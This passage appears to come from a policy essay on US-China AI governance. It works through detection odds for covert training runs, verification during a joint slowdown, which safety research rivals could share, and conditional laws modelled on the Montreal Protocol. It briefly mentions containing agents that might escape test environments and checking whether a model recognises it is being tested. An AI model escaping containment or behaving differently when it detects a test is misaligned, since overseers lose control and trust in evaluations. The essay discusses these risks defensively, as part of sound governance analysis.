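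Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the country has hidden the site so well that none of the checks work, with domestically made chips under a military base run by a few carefully chosen staff. For each check's average chance of success to stay the same, its chance in the other 60% of cases must rise, to about 83%, 67% and 50% respectively. At least one check then succeeds in about 97% of those cases, so the overall chance of detection is 0.6 × 97%, or about 58%.

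Two extra checks now raise the chance of detection only from 50% to 58%, because the same precautions defeat all three. A fourth check with the same weakness could never raise it above 60%. Money would be better spent on a method that still works at a military base, such as intelligence from inside the government.

Deterrence also depends on the route where cheating is least likely to be detected. If the country could run the same training inside a declared data centre with only a 30% chance of detection, it would do that, and better satellites would make no difference. A 58% chance of detection deters a cheater that weighs gains against losses if the penalty is worth about three quarters of the prize, but at 30% the penalty must be more than twice the prize.

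False alarms limit how harsh the first response can be. Suppose satellites check 1,000 suspicious buildings, one of which hides a banned site, and wrongly flag 2% of the innocent ones. They would produce about 20 false alarms and at most one correct flag. A flag alone therefore justifies asking questions and requesting a visit, but not sanctions. Baker and colleagues describe a similar series of escalating responses that starts with requests for clarification, moves to closer inspection, and ends with a temporary halt at the suspect site and partial penalties.

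### When cheating on a slowdown comes to light

A joint slowdown also depends on timing, because detecting cheating helps only if there is still time to react. Suppose both countries agreed to a full halt while the United States was 90 days ahead, but China secretly continued at its usual speed. If American inspectors noticed after 60 days, the United States would still be 30 days ahead and could restart. If they took 120 days, it would be 30 days behind. The lead therefore protects the United States only if its inspectors can detect cheating before China catches up.

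China has no lead to protect it if the United States cheats. If the United States cheated for 60 days, its lead would grow from 90 days to 150. China therefore has at least as much reason as the United States to insist on good verification, a point that gets little attention in American debates about whether China would cheat.

Some research would also escape the checks. A small team can look for better algorithms without a large training run, and if AI systems do that research, a modest number of hidden chips might be enough. Today a joint slowdown would have to rely on chip records, satellites, inspections and spies. These methods could probably expose a cheater that kept training at full scale, but not one that quietly continued research. A partial slowdown, such as a required interval between larger training runs, would give a cheater less to gain than a full halt would.

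### Safety research that is safe to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers of working with a rival. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The first danger is real because some safety methods also make products better. Training models on human feedback made them both better behaved and more useful.

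Bucknall and colleagues found verification research and shared protocols the most suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used doesn't show anyone how to train a better model. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Joint work on verification tools could let one country build in a flaw that helps it cheat later, so the researchers suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find bugs.

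Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations are riskier. Computing power that one side provides for safety research can also train ordinary models, and a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons can reveal which knowledge is dangerous. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could avoid revealing that knowledge if officials kept the questions secret and explained how they organise a test, how many attempts they allow and how they check whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

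At the Brookings discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to measure the risk of losing control and how to build test environments that a model can't escape. After July, American developers have an obvious interest in both. A method for containing agents would help a Chinese company run its own agents more safely, and perhaps a little more profitably, but the benefit to everyone else seems to clearly outweigh that advantage.

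There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Some AI safety techniques will be harder to separate from the technology they protect.

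James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same discussion that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the necessary data, and he preferred to discuss standards and principles. He is probably right about the next year or two. But countries would get some of that data through joint work on verification, so it makes sense to start that work before anyone is ready to negotiate limits.

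### Rules that wait for the other side

A country can also pass a rule that takes effect only when others adopt a similar one. Congress could enact a limit on large training runs that starts 90 days after the government certifies that China has adopted an equivalent limit and that American inspectors can check it. The limit would end if the certification lapsed. American companies would give up nothing while China stayed out, so the objection to acting alone would not apply. Beijing would know what it could get in return for restraint and could pass a matching law.

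Someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent, and an official who dislikes the rule could withhold certification indefinitely. Conditions can also be too strict. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. It is still not in force 30 years later, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified it.

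Making every safety rule wait for China's agreement would be a mistake. Incident reports and short tests before release hardly reduce the American lead, so delaying them would sacrifice safety for almost no benefit. Waiting makes sense for limits on training and on the pace of development, because a country that adopted them alone could lose its lead.

The most successful conditional agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them switch. China joined in 1991, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

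China's record under the Montreal Protocol is evidence against the claim that no agreement could bind it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The cheating went on for several years, but outsiders detected it without Beijing's help. After the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, the cheating largely stopped and emissions fell.

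The success with ozone chemicals would be hard to repeat with AI. CFC-11 drifts into the air, where foreign instruments can measure it, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, but there is no harmless substitute for a more capable model. A two-thirds market-share threshold would not work either, because the United States alone has received 72% of recent AI computing power and could meet it without China.

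The Montreal Protocol's trade clauses are even harder to copy. They worked because a country could escape the restrictions by joining. The United States already withholds its best chips from China and has not offered to sell them in return for safety commitments, so accepting limits would not get China better chips. To use chips as the protocol's members used trade, the United States would have to be willing to relax some controls once China had accepted inspections. That would help Chinese developers catch up, and few people in Washington currently support it.
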